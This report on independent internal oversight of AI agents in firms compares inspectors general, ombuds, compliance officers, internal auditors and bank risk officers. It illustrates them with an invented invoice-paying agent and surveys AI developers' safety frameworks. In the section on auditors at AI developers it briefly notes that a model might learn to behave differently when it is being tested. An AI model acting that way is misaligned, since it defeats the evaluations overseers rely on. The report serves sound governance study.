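# Independent internal oversight of AI agents in firms

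## What internal oversight offices are and how they can fail

In independent internal oversight of AI agents, people inside a firm find out what its AI agents do, report what they find and get faults corrected, even when managers would rather not hear about them. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools with limited human supervision. An overseer is a person inside the firm whose job is to check the agents and the managers who deploy them. An oversight office is the unit where overseers work, whatever the firm calls it. Much of the evidence on how to set up these roles comes from older offices that oversee people: inspectors general in government agencies, ombuds offices, compliance and risk officers, and internal auditors.

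In an invented case, a firm's accounts department uses an agent to pay suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and releases the money. The department's manager, whose bonus rises with savings on staff, asks one of his employees to check the agent's work. She notices that it sometimes pays twice when a supplier sends the same bill in two formats. Fixing this would require holding some payments for human review, which would reduce the savings. The manager also writes her annual appraisal. Nobody has told her to keep quiet, and she may well speak up. But she cannot open the full payment logs without his permission, she has nobody else to tell, and it is unclear who could make him change the agent.

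### Inspector general, ombuds and compliance officer

The United States Congress addressed a similar problem in federal agencies with the Inspector General Act of 1978. An inspector general (IG) heads an audit and investigation office inside an agency and reports to the agency's head and Congress. The U.S. Code's *Purpose and establishment of Offices of Inspector General* (2002) provides for "independent and objective units" that audit and investigate the agency's programmes, recommend policies against fraud and waste, and keep the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" about problems. The U.S. Code's *Duties and responsibilities* adds the review of laws and regulations that affect the agency. Under the text published by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, an IG may not take a cash bonus and gets legal advice from a counsel who reports to an IG. IGs issue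 findings and recommendations, but the agency's managers decide what to change. IGs also generally may not run the agency's own programmes (Laguarda, 2021, *Challenges to the Independence of Inspectors General in Robust Congressional Oversight*). An IG in the accounts department would pull the logs, count the double payments and report the count to people above the department's manager.

An organizational ombuds, by contrast, is a confidential, informal and neutral person whom staff can consult about a concern. The American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026) urges every US state to adopt a model act on the role. The act lets an ombuds talk with people at all levels, point out procedural irregularities, refer visitors to the right office and warn leaders about emerging or systemic concerns. The ombuds may not make policy decisions, judge disputes, take part in discipline or conduct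 formal investigations. Telling the ombuds does not count as telling the firm, because the office does not accept formal notice of complaints. Confidentiality has a few exceptions, such as an imminent risk of serious harm. The employee could therefore describe the double payments without her manager learning of it, and the ombuds could let senior leaders know that staff had doubts about the agent, but someone else would have to establish how much money had gone out.

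The chief compliance officer (CCO) is the executive responsible for the firm's programme to prevent and detect breaches of law and policy. Compliance officers may do most of what an ombuds may not, including receiving formal complaints, investigating, and taking part in discipline and policy decisions. For that reason, the American Bar Association's commentary on the model act says it is nearly impossible for a compliance officer to serve as ombuds and stay adequately independent. A CCO may not promise secrecy. Compliance officers interviewed for The Practice's *The Chief Compliance Officer* (2016) complained that colleagues were afraid to talk to them because compliance officers had no duty to keep confidences.

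Public authorities influence the post but do not fill it. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2010), whose guidelines cover the sentencing of convicted organisations, asks that the people who run a compliance programme day to day have adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board or one of its committees. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells prosecutors to ask whether a programme is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively".

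### Internal audit, the risk officer and the three lines

The last two offices are internal audit and the chief risk officer (CRO). Internal audit is a team inside the firm that answers to the board and checks whether risk management and controls work. The CRO, found mostly in banks, is the executive responsible for measuring and limiting the risks the firm takes.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, uses a "three lines model" to explain how such posts fit together. The first line is the people who run an activity and own its risks. The second line is specialists, such as compliance and risk officers, who help set limits on the activity, monitor those limits and challenge the people running it. Internal audit is the third line and examines the work of both. In the invoice case, the accounts manager runs the agent. The risk officer might cap the sum that the agent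 can release alone and monitor whether the cap is kept. Internal audit would later ask whether the cap made sense, whether the manager kept to it, and whether the risk officer noticed any breaches. The employee belongs to the manager's own team, so her check, however careful, is part of the first line.

The IIA argues in its position paper on the model that compliance and risk officers are "never fully independent from management" because their advice and challenge form part of management's own decisions. This is true even where a regulator requires them to report directly to the board, as in some financial institutions. The paper bases internal audit's independence on accountability to the board, unrestricted access to people and data, and freedom from interference in planning and doing its work. The board hires and fires the head of audit, and auditors decline to vouch for anything they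 run or have recently run.

The lines describe roles, and the paper allows one team or even one person to fill both the first and second, which a small firm may have little choice but to do. The risk grows when the auditor starts doing second-line work. The statement that replaced the position paper in July 2026 calls for safeguards when this happens (IIA, 2026). *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* says the new statement otherwise keeps the core structure (Mims, 2026). An IG resembles an internal auditor with an additional duty to report outside the organisation. An ombuds has no obvious place in the model, because the office offers a safe conversation and gives no formal assurance that anything works.

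### Independence, objectivity and capture

An overseer's post is independent to the extent that the people under scrutiny cannot direct the work, cut its funding, punish the overseer or block access to evidence. Objectivity is a quality of the overseer's judgement, which should follow the evidence without favour. A firm can write independence into a charter, but it can only make objectivity more likely. The two often go together, but not always. The employee in accounts might write a scrupulously fair report while her manager controls her pay, and an auditor whom nobody can dismiss might admire the agent too much to examine it closely.

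The IG statute never defines independence, and Laguarda argues that the word therefore means whatever each IG takes it to mean. Some reformers understand it as freedom to choose one's own activities, including close cooperation with the agency. Laguarda objects that an IG can freely choose to do the agency's work and so stop being separate from the agency. His opening example is the Department of Transportation, where the IG's investigations of rule violations "complement" the department's own enforcement programmes. He concedes that the work is worthwhile, but it gives the IG a stake in programmes that the office exists to judge. The same could happen in the accounts department, even with good intentions. If the employee helps to tune the rules by which the agent matches invoices, she will have to look for faults in her own rules at the next review.

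An overseer is captured when they serve the interests of the people they oversee rather than the purpose of their post. This can happen without a bribe or even a conscious decision. The employee may come to see the double payments as normal early problems because her lunch companions do, or she may leave them out of a summary because she is worried about her upcoming appraisal.

From outside, a captured overseer is hard to tell from an incompetent or powerless one, since in each case the agent goes on paying twice, but the remedies differ. If the employee cannot read the logs well enough to find the fault, she needs training or expert help. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes one form of such help, "co-sourcing", in which the internal team keeps its charter and reporting lines and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. If she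 finds the fault and reports it plainly but gets no response, she needs authority. If she finds it but plays it down in her report, the firm has to change who appoints, pays and appraises her, because more training will only make her better at knowing what to leave out.

Lack of power is easy to overlook when the organisation chart looks right. The Practice's article draws on interviews with 70 general counsels and compliance officers at large US companies and concludes that titles and reporting lines do not amount to influence. One compliance officer said that a chief executive would still turn to the general counsel as the trusted adviser, even if the chief compliance officer reported directly to the top. The Practice acknowledges that the sample was small and not random, and the article uses the interviews to argue against separate compliance departments. The interviews are therefore better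 evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

Accusations of capture are also weak evidence by themselves. Sherman Funk, who served as IG at the Commerce and State Departments, told Congress that its members tended to see IGs as "patsies who sell out regularly to agency management", while agency managers saw the same officials as "finks who leak to Congress on a daily basis". A firm may also want the appearance of oversight more than the substance. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) extends this worry from external audit to internal audit. Such a firm has no need to capture anyone, because it can hire a competent, honest person and withhold what she needs to do the job.

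### See, report, act

A fault gets corrected through an oversight office only if someone in the office sees it, reports it, and gets a response. This gives a simple chain:

chance a fault is corrected = chance it is seen × chance it is reported once seen × chance it is acted on once reported

Suppose, with invented figures, that the employee sees 80 per cent of the agent's faults, reports 60 per cent of those she sees, and gets action on 70 per cent of those she reports. About one fault in three then gets corrected (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.34). Monitoring software that showed her every fault would raise this share only to 0.42. Acting on every report would raise it to 0.48, and reporting every fault she sees would raise it to 0.56. Perfecting one step divides the share by that step's current rate, so the weakest step offers the largest gain. Firms may still be tempted to start with monitoring,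 because buying software is easier than getting employees to report what they see.

| Link | In the invoice case | Design features that mainly raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | The employee finds the double payments | Access rights (power to obtain records, systems and interviews without the manager's consent); technical skill; confidential channels for staff who know something |
| Reported once seen | She tells someone above the manager, in plain terms | A reporting line that bypasses the manager; removal protection (limits on who may dismiss her and why); pay outside his control; rules against retaliation, meaning harm to her job or career for speaking up |
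| Acted on once reported | Someone makes the manager change the agent | Stop authority (power to halt the agent without a manager's prior approval); a route to the board; deadlines for a reply |

Incompetence mostly lowers the first figure and lack of power mostly lowers the last, although an overseer without access rights also sees little. Capture mostly lowers the middle figure, and it affects some faults more than others. The average of 60 per cent could combine a rate of 90 per cent for trivial faults with 30 per cent for faults that threaten the manager's bonus, if the two kinds were equally common. With the other figures unchanged, the firm would then correct half of the trivial faults but only 17 per cent of those that threaten the bonus, and a count of reports filed would not reveal this difference.

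A feature that strengthens one link can weaken another. When Congress considered tighter limits on the removal of IGs during George W. Bush's presidency, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, convened a panel that included IGs and their supporters. Most of the panel opposed the limits because they worried that a protected IG would be cut off from the agency's leadership and staff, according to Anne Joseph O'Connell's *Watchdogs at large* (Brookings, 2020). In the invented example, suppose removal protection raises reporting from 0.6 to 0.9, but colleagues stop confiding in the employee and her sight falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The result is 0.32, slightly worse than before. Whether protection isolates overseers that much is an empirical question that the panel's worry does not settle.

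### Where the comparison with agencies breaks down

An IG whose agency head is indifferent can turn to Congress, which controls the agency's money and can demand answers. A firm has no legislature, so the overseer's last resort inside it is the board, which usually chose the chief executive and answers to shareholders who may like the savings as much as the accounts manager does. Regulators, courts and prosecutors apply some pressure from outside, but much of it comes after the harm. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a dedicated audit team, possibly an IG's office, for a government-led project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. That IG would still have public institutions around it, whereas a private firm that sets up an IG's office gets the office without them. Even a legislature doesn't guarantee an IG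 much protection. In 2020 the president removed several IGs, and the duty to notify Congress beforehand had "little bite in practice", according to the Brookings report.

AI agents can also work much faster than the employees these offices were set up to oversee. IGs send Congress regular reports twice a year, which is tolerable when people run the programme. Suppose a clerk handles 60 invoices a day and pays one in a hundred twice, making six double payments in ten working days. An agent with the same error rate that pays 400 invoices an hour, day and night, makes 960 in ten days. These figures are also invented, but they illustrate a spending problem that the chain leaves out, since a fault can count as "corrected" after most of the money has gone. Speed therefore makes stop authority more valuable for agents than the record of human offices suggests.

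Copies of one AI agent are likely to make the same mistake, whereas human clerks make different ones. If an overseer finds the fault, the firm may be able to fix it in every copy, but a missed fault may spread through every account the firm has. An overseer who relies on an AI checker built on the same model as the agent also risks a common-cause failure, in which the agent and the checker both fail because they depend on the same component.

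The older offices are therefore a poor guide to how an overseer should watch an agent, whose work can leave a complete log and run to more transactions than anyone could read. They are much more useful for understanding what happens after the employee has found the double payments, because a person must still decide whether to report them, and a human manager must still decide whether to give up part of his bonus.

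## Who oversees AI agents in firms today

The companies that build the most capable AI models also use them as agents in their own research, sometimes before releasing them. Outsiders learn who oversees these agents mostly from the developers' safety frameworks, which are published policies on how each company will handle catastrophic risks. A firm that only buys agents usually has no such document, so anyone who oversees them probably works in an office that existed before the firm bought them.

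### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives much of the oversight work to one employee. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer to put the policy into practice. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, ensures that the work has enough resources, settles questions of interpretation and receives reports of possible breaches. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report on its models. After staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it, the chief executive and the officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. They inform the board afterwards. The procedure contains no rule for a disagreement between the two, and the policy's governance section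 does not specify whom the officer reports to.

If the employee in accounts held this post, she would approve the payment agent together with the chief executive and then receive any complaints that they should not have approved it. Her approval would give her real power over the launch but also make her a poor judge of whether it was wise. Anthropic partly allows for this by letting staff also report a breach to at least one executive who does not work under the officer, and by sending complaints about the officer to a board member as well.

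The policy also covers some models that Anthropic uses only internally. A Risk Report must include such a model if Anthropic determines that it could pose much greater risks of sabotage or runaway automated research than earlier reports covered. Any model that runs large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this threshold automatically. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model meets the threshold, and later reports cover other decisions to use such models internally. The officer may have approved the deployment beforehand, but outsiders will usually read the reasoning after the agents have started work.

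The Long-Term Benefit Trust is further removed from daily decisions. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees, with arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the trust holds a single share that elects a majority of the board and never expires. The trustees answer mainly to one another because existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, as Anthropic explained when it announced Richard Fontaine's appointment.

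Under the scaling policy, the trust approves the choice of outside reviewers for Risk Reports and can ask for a review itself. If the case for deployment depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. This gives the trust a direct say over deployment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as an extra commitment for "special cases". In ordinary cases, the trust can influence a particular agent indirectly, by choosing directors who will press the chief executive.

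Even that influence is less secure than a board majority suggests. In October 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust could fill four of the seven board seats. One of the four was vacant, so the trust and the shareholders had each chosen three directors. The chief executive breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest, so an evenly split board could have left the decision to the executive it supervises, although directors do not have to vote in blocs. The trust agreement was unpublished, but loops presumed that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

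Anthropic described another check on the trust's power in its filing for the sale later that month. The seven founders would jointly control one share carrying 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of every director the trust does not pick. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Besides Fontaine, the trust's members in October were the head of a health charity, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and the fifth seat was empty.

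### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the provisions. A Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews reports on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work, then makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. The leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and may act without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board itself may reverse a decision or order a different course.

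The advisory group can therefore criticise a launch without having approved it, which Anthropic's officer cannot do. However, the leadership can ignore the group. The committee has the board's authority behind it, but it can only ask about matters it knows exist.

Outsiders can no longer tell from Google DeepMind's framework who makes decisions. An earlier version named three councils: one for the safety of artificial general intelligence, one for responsibility and safety, and one for trust and compliance. The next version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may simplify its public documents while its internal process stays the same or even improves. Still, an employee who wanted to challenge a decision about an agent could not learn from the newer version whom to approach.

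Other developers assign oversight differently. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has a governance board whose members include its top lawyer, the executive in charge of technology risk and two senior managers responsible for the responsible use of AI. Naver, a South Korean internet company, leaves final decisions to its board or the board's risk committee. When a model crosses a critical threshold at Amazon, evaluators report it to the company's security chief, its lawyers and the senior vice president whose team developed the model. Like the accounts manager, the senior vice president needs to know about the fault but probably has more to lose than anyone else from acting on it.

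### How the frameworks score on independent oversight

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The median governance score was 20 per cent, but a company that copied the best provision on every governance criterion would have scored 75 per cent. That 55-point gap was the widest in the four areas they examined. They suggest that the problem in governance may be developers' failure to adopt existing practices, since other industries have long used risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors. Measuring the risks of new AI models, by contrast, may require methods that nobody has yet invented.

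The twelve developers scored especially low on internal audit, and seven scored zero: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Microsoft had the highest score, 50 per cent, because it places its framework under the company's "independent internal audit". Its wording doesn't make clear whether the auditors would examine AI risks and controls or only check that staff had followed procedure. G42 and Anthropic scored 25 per cent, and Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10 per cent. Eight developers scored zero on having an executive risk officer, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

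These figures measure what companies have promised in public, and companies may do more or less than they promise. Amazon probably has internal auditors, since it is a listed company and internal audit is standard in listed companies, but it scores zero because its framework does not commit them to examining AI risk. A high score can also overstate what a company does. Stelling and colleagues observe that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. The law may also discourage clear promises, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

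Some of the scores are also out of date. The provisions quoted for Anthropic come from the policy it used before a rewrite in February 2026. In the current version, Anthropic promises a regular internal review, without specifying who will conduct it, and a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures. The outside review does not cover whether those procedures improved safety.

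There is much less evidence of what firms do in practice. Anthropic has a stress-testing team whose job is to show how the company's methods for aligning its models could fail. It has also paired its own analysis of sabotage risk with an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Both arrangements challenge the company's work, but they come from one company and concern particular technical questions. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, by Francesca Gomez and colleagues, found little evidence that anyone checks developers' wider governance, their organisational controls or their compliance with their own frameworks. Existing external checks also largely left out the risks from models that developers use internally before release, so the agents closest to a developer's own research had some of the weakest outside scrutiny.

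### The case for internal auditors at AI developers

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that auditors would help keep the board informed. Most directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. A head of audit can tell the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on the size of the company's risks.

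In 2023, OpenAI's board lost trust in the chief executive, Sam Altman, and dismissed him. Members reportedly felt that he had withheld information and lied to them. He returned, and some directors resigned after criticism from staff and the public. Schuett warns that many of the facts are not public and that nobody can tell whether an audit team would have changed the outcome.

Schuett's more specific proposals concern the tests that developers run on their models. A developer may leave out an important test, or a laboratory result may not hold in real use. The people who interpret the results often built the model and want to release it, so they may play down a bad result without realising it. A model might also learn to behave differently when someone is testing it. An auditor could question the choice of tests, sit in on discussions of the results and try to predict later results from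 earlier ones. The auditor could also interview staff to find out whether they follow the safety framework in substance, since a pause would cost the company a great deal and everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. He adds that auditors could receive concerns from whistleblowers.

He also has reservations. Audits take up busy researchers' time and could delay a release by weeks or months, although he thinks this might benefit both the company and society. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent, so he wants outside checks as well as internal ones. The benefits also depend on the individuals involved, and few people know both AI and auditing. He recommends that developers both teach auditors about AI and teach AI specialists to audit.

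Even so, he thinks developers should have auditors. He cites studies from other industries that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But well-run companies may be more likely to pay for good auditors, which could explain the link, and when he wrote, no frontier developer seemed to have an audit team that anyone could study. The argument that boards need the information auditors provide is stronger than the statistical evidence, because it applies wherever directors depend on executives for bad news about their own projects.

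### What to audit, who should do it and how often

Gomez and colleagues turn the general case into a set of choices, starting with what the auditors should examine. They distinguish three levels, and the table shows how each applies to the invoice agent.

| Level | What auditors examine | In the invoice case | How quickly findings go out of date | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's behaviour, its dangerous capabilities and the reliability of tests | Whether the model recognises the same bill in two formats | Quickly | High |
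| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and response to incidents | Whether the log shows double payments and sets off an alert | Less quickly | Medium |
| Governance | Who decides, who is told and who can override | Whether anyone above the manager hears about the alert | Slowly | Low |

Governance audits are the cheapest, but also the easiest for an unsafe firm to pass. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit agency that had risk registers and written procedures but left a known software flaw unpatched until attackers exploited it in 2017. Audits of the model get closest to the source of the danger, but they need scarce specialists and have to be repeated often. For agents, system audits seem the best place to start, because they cover the permissions and logs that determine how much damage an agent can do, and IT auditors already know how to do much of the work.

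The second choice is who should carry out the audits. An in-house team knows the company and can work inside its security perimeter, but outsiders may doubt the team's independence. A company that outsources all its audits gains experienced auditors quickly, but it has to share more sensitive information with people who know less about how its systems work. Gomez and colleagues favour co-sourcing, a mix of the two led by a head of audit inside the company. A company can also change its arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, used only outside auditors in 2018, then a mixture, and had a largely in-house team by 2024.

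The usual standard is to audit high-risk areas about once a year. Developers were releasing major models roughly every 110 days, so about three releases could pass between audits. Quarterly audits would keep up better but would take engineers away from safety work, so Gomez and colleagues reserve them for the riskiest areas and for the period after a serious incident. They also describe "rapid" reviews that take six to eight weeks, which is still a long time for an agent. In the invented accounts department example, an agent that makes 96 double payments a day would make 4,032 during a six-week review.

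Continuous auditing uses software to check records as they arrive. It works well for logs and access controls, and it spares staff repeated requests for documents. But somebody has to audit the software, and the method requires engineering skills that many audit teams lack. It would be sensible to have software count double payments and have people investigate each year why nobody acted on the results.

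### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a firmer reason to set up some of this oversight. Under its eighth commitment, a company that signs must decide and document who is responsible for assessing how it identifies, reduces and monitors systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The board or an equivalent body must receive the results. According to Gomez and colleagues, a signatory can choose how to staff and structure this work, so it could use its own auditors, outside ones or both.

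Signing the Code is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. The commitment ensures that directors receive some assessment, but it cannot ensure that the assessor is hard to intimidate or that the directors respond. It applies only to companies that provide powerful models. A firm that buys an agent to pay its suppliers has no such duty under the Code, although the Act's separate rules on human oversight may apply to some of its systems.

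### Firms that buy and deploy agents

A large firm that buys agents often already has offices that could oversee them. Most listed companies have adopted the three lines model, as Schuett reports. But these offices will oversee the accounts department's payment agent only if someone has added it to the list of things that the risk officer monitors and the auditors examine. If the firm treats the agent as ordinary office software, the employee who checks invoices may remain its only overseer.

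IT auditors are the obvious candidates to take over the oversight of AI agents. Research on their work, which Schuett applies to AI, suggests that good audits depend on a clear scope, an established method, enough time, support from senior managers, prompt and honest answers from the people being audited, and help in adapting when the organisation changes. A firm that buys an agent can supply most of these. An established method is harder to supply, because auditing an agent involves more than checking passwords and backups.

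Buyers also cannot inspect much of the model behind an agent. An auditor at the firm can find out who can change the agent's matching rules and whether the log records every payment, but will probably have to rely on the supplier for evidence about the model. Suppliers' safety frameworks are little help with double payments because they cover catastrophes such as biological weapons and loss of control. Someone at the buying firm therefore has to test the agent on the firm's own invoices.

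Banks have the most experience with that kind of test. They use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold, and people who did not build a model examine it before and during its use. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, called the aim of this work "effective challenge" and wrote that it depends on competence, incentives and influence. Those conditions correspond closely to seeing a fault, reporting it and getting someone to act.

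International standards for banks also cover conflicts of interest that would arise with agents. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets those standards, has warned about audit providers that also sell consultancy, and about auditors who examine controls they recently helped to design. A firm that moves one of the payment agent's developers into its audit team would need to keep her from auditing that agent for a while.

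Agents are nevertheless harder to validate than most lending models. A bank can run a lending model on old loans and check how well it predicted which borrowers defaulted. The payment agent chooses its own steps, and its behaviour can change when the supplier updates the model or when someone in accounts connects a new tool. A validator who approved the agent would have to test it again after each such change, and would first need someone to tell her about it.

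## Reporting lines: who the overseer answers to

Whoever tests the payment agent after each update also needs someone to report the results to. An organisation chart shows this as a single line from the overseer to a boss, but that line covers several powers, which a firm can divide among different people without changing the chart.

### Four powers behind one line

A boss may hold any or all of four powers over the overseer: deciding what she examines and for how long, setting her pay, dismissing her, and receiving her findings, either in her own words or as shortened by someone else. The accounts manager holds all four over the employee who checks his agent. Suppose the firm announces that she now reports to the audit committee, the directors who supervise its accounts and auditors. The manager still writes her appraisal and turns her reports into a quarterly summary for the committee.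 The organization chart looks much better, but the committee will hear about the double payments only if the manager decides to mention them.

Internal audit customarily divides these powers by having the head of audit report "functionally" to the board and "administratively" to the chief executive. Administrative reporting covers routine matters such as office space and leave, but it can also include the audit team's budget and the head's own evaluation. Those two powers give the chief executive a good deal of influence over an auditor who is supposed to answer to the board.

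Under the US sentencing guidelines, the person who runs a company's compliance programme can report findings to the board and have a different boss for every other purpose. A convicted company usually gets no credit for its programme if senior people took part in the crime. It may still get credit if it meets several conditions, including that the person who runs the programme has "direct reporting obligations" to the board. The Sentencing Commission defines these as express authority to speak to the board in person, promptly about any suspected crime and at least once a year about how well the programme works.

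### Bank risk officers in the 2007–2008 crisis

Banks provide some of the most direct evidence on reporting lines, because their chief risk officers (CROs) answered to different people when the financial crisis hit them all at once. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, expected the reporting line to matter because the chief executive's goal of increasing sales, assets and profits can conflict with the CRO's job of limiting the risks the bank takes to achieve that growth. A CRO who reports to the chief executive may be overruled before any director hears about the disagreement.

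One study compared how US banks organised their risk management in 2006, the last full year before the financial crisis, with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. It had basic information on 372 banks but could establish the reporting line for only 85, most of them larger banks. The chief risk officer (CRO) reported directly to the board at seven of the 85 and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 had neither arrangement. Before the crisis, most banks had no CRO, only a head of risk who usually answered to the chief financial officer.

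The average bank in the group of 85 lost 26 per cent of its share value. Aebi and colleagues then adjusted for 14 other characteristics, including size, capital and the share of assets held as loans. Compared with banks that had neither arrangement, share returns were about 24 percentage points higher where the CRO reported to the board and about 28 points lower where the CRO reported to the chief executive. Calculations with different sets of governance measures gave differences of about 24 to 33 points and 28 to 37 points respectively. Total profits for 2007 and 2008, as a percentage of shareholders' equity in 2006, were also 9.5 points higher where the CRO reported to the board and 16.6 points lower where the CRO reported to the chief executive.

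A CRO's seat on the bank's executive board, its top management team, made no significant difference to share returns, either in the group of 85 (coefficient −0.040) or among all 372 banks (−0.024). The averages in the paper imply that all six CROs who reported to the chief executive had such a seat, as did five of the seven who reported to the board. The seat therefore cannot explain much of the difference between these two groups.

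That difference of 52 percentage points is twice the average bank's loss, which seems far too much for a reporting line to have caused by itself. The group also had only seven banks, so if one of them had returned 50 points less, the group's average would have fallen by seven points.

Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish causation. They measured reporting lines before the crisis, so losses in the crisis could not have determined who the CRO reported to. But a bank whose CRO reports to the board may also be more cautious in ways that annual reports do not record, and that caution may have protected it. Economists often address this problem with an "instrument", something that affects a bank's returns only by changing the reporting line, but the study had no valid one. The data also do not show who set a CRO's pay or could dismiss him, so a "line to the board" may have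 meant different things at each of the seven banks. Aebi and colleagues still recommend that the chief executive and the CRO stand at the same level, ideally with both reporting to the board, and they accept that this may reduce performance in normal years.

Their results on boards complicate the recommendation. Banks with a dedicated risk committee did worse than others (a coefficient of −0.307), but each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with an improvement of 0.048. On those figures, a committee would have had to meet six or seven times a year to offset the difference, and the average committee met about four times. Banks with more independent directors did no better, and in some versions of the analysis they had worse returns. Aebi and colleagues suspect that boards had pushed banks to maximise shareholders' wealth before the crisis, which meant taking the risks that later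 went wrong. If so, a CRO who reported directly to the board would have been warning it about risks it had encouraged.

### Rank, pay and an active committee

David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the US mortgage company Freddie Mac, tried to alert his senior managers to the dangers of subprime lending but could not restrain them. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) mention him in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* as an example of a risk manager without real power. In that study, which *The Journal of Finance* published in 2013, they examine whether banks took less risk when their risk managers had more standing.

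They built an index for 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. It combines six measures:

- whether the bank has a CRO or someone with an equivalent job
- whether the CRO is an executive officer
- whether the CRO is among the five highest-paid executives
- the CRO's pay, without shares and options, as a proportion of the chief executive's total pay
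- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee meets more often than the average one

The weights are set by principal component analysis, a statistical method, so the researchers do not have to decide which measure matters most. Their main outcome is "tail risk", the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. Across the sample it was 4.7 per cent.

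From 1995 to 2010, banks that scored higher on the index in one year had lower tail risk in the next. A score one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between banks, went with 5.4 per cent lower tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found a 13.2 per cent reduction when they compared each bank with itself over time, enough to cut the average loss on a bad day from 4.7 to about 4.1 per cent. During the crisis, the same difference in a bank's earlier score went with 10.6 per cent lower tail risk and an 89 per cent higher return on assets. Ellul and Yerramilli warn readers to be "very cautious" with the crisis figures, which come from simple comparisons between banks and do not apply to normal years. Outside the crisis, banks with high scores had no better share returns than others.

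The explanation could again be that cautious banks both take fewer risks and hire stronger risk managers. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this in the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Banks that suffered badly in it had lower scores afterward and did not strengthen their controls more than other banks, so they seem to have kept the same approach to risk despite their losses. To better isolate cause and effect, the researchers predicted each bank's score from the changes that other banks of similar size had made after 1998. The link between higher scores and lower tail risk remained, though the statistical evidence for it was weaker. They conclude that shifts in a bank's appetite for risk cannot fully explain the link.

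None of the six measures records who the CRO reports to. A highly paid executive CRO who answers only to the chief executive would score as well as one who answers only to the board. An alternative version of the index includes an item called "reports to board", but it concerns a committee of managers, usually the one that handles the bank's assets and liabilities. The index is therefore evidence about the CRO's standing, but it cannot confirm what Aebi and colleagues found about the reporting line.

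When Ellul and Yerramilli split the index into its two parts, higher profits in the crisis were associated mainly with the CRO's relative pay. Fewer bad loans, lower tail risk and better share returns were associated mainly with an experienced and active board committee. Neither part had a significant link with tail risk when they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, so the split deserves less weight than the index as a whole. Still, it fits the finding about frequent meetings. An overseer probably gains more from a committee that understands her reports and meets often than from one that is only formally above her.

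### When the law requires a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provided a better test of cause and effect, because it forced some banks to create posts that others already had. It required listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a CRO as well. The CRO had to report directly to both the chief executive and the committee.

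In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues compared banks that had to create the new posts with banks that already complied. If the posts reduced risk, it should have fallen further at the banks that had just created them. The researchers also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with similar ones just below it. They summarised the results of 120 versions of the analysis in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). Risk fell significantly in 3 per cent of them, rose significantly in 14 per cent and did not change significantly in the rest. The researchers concluded that the required posts had no causal effect on risk.

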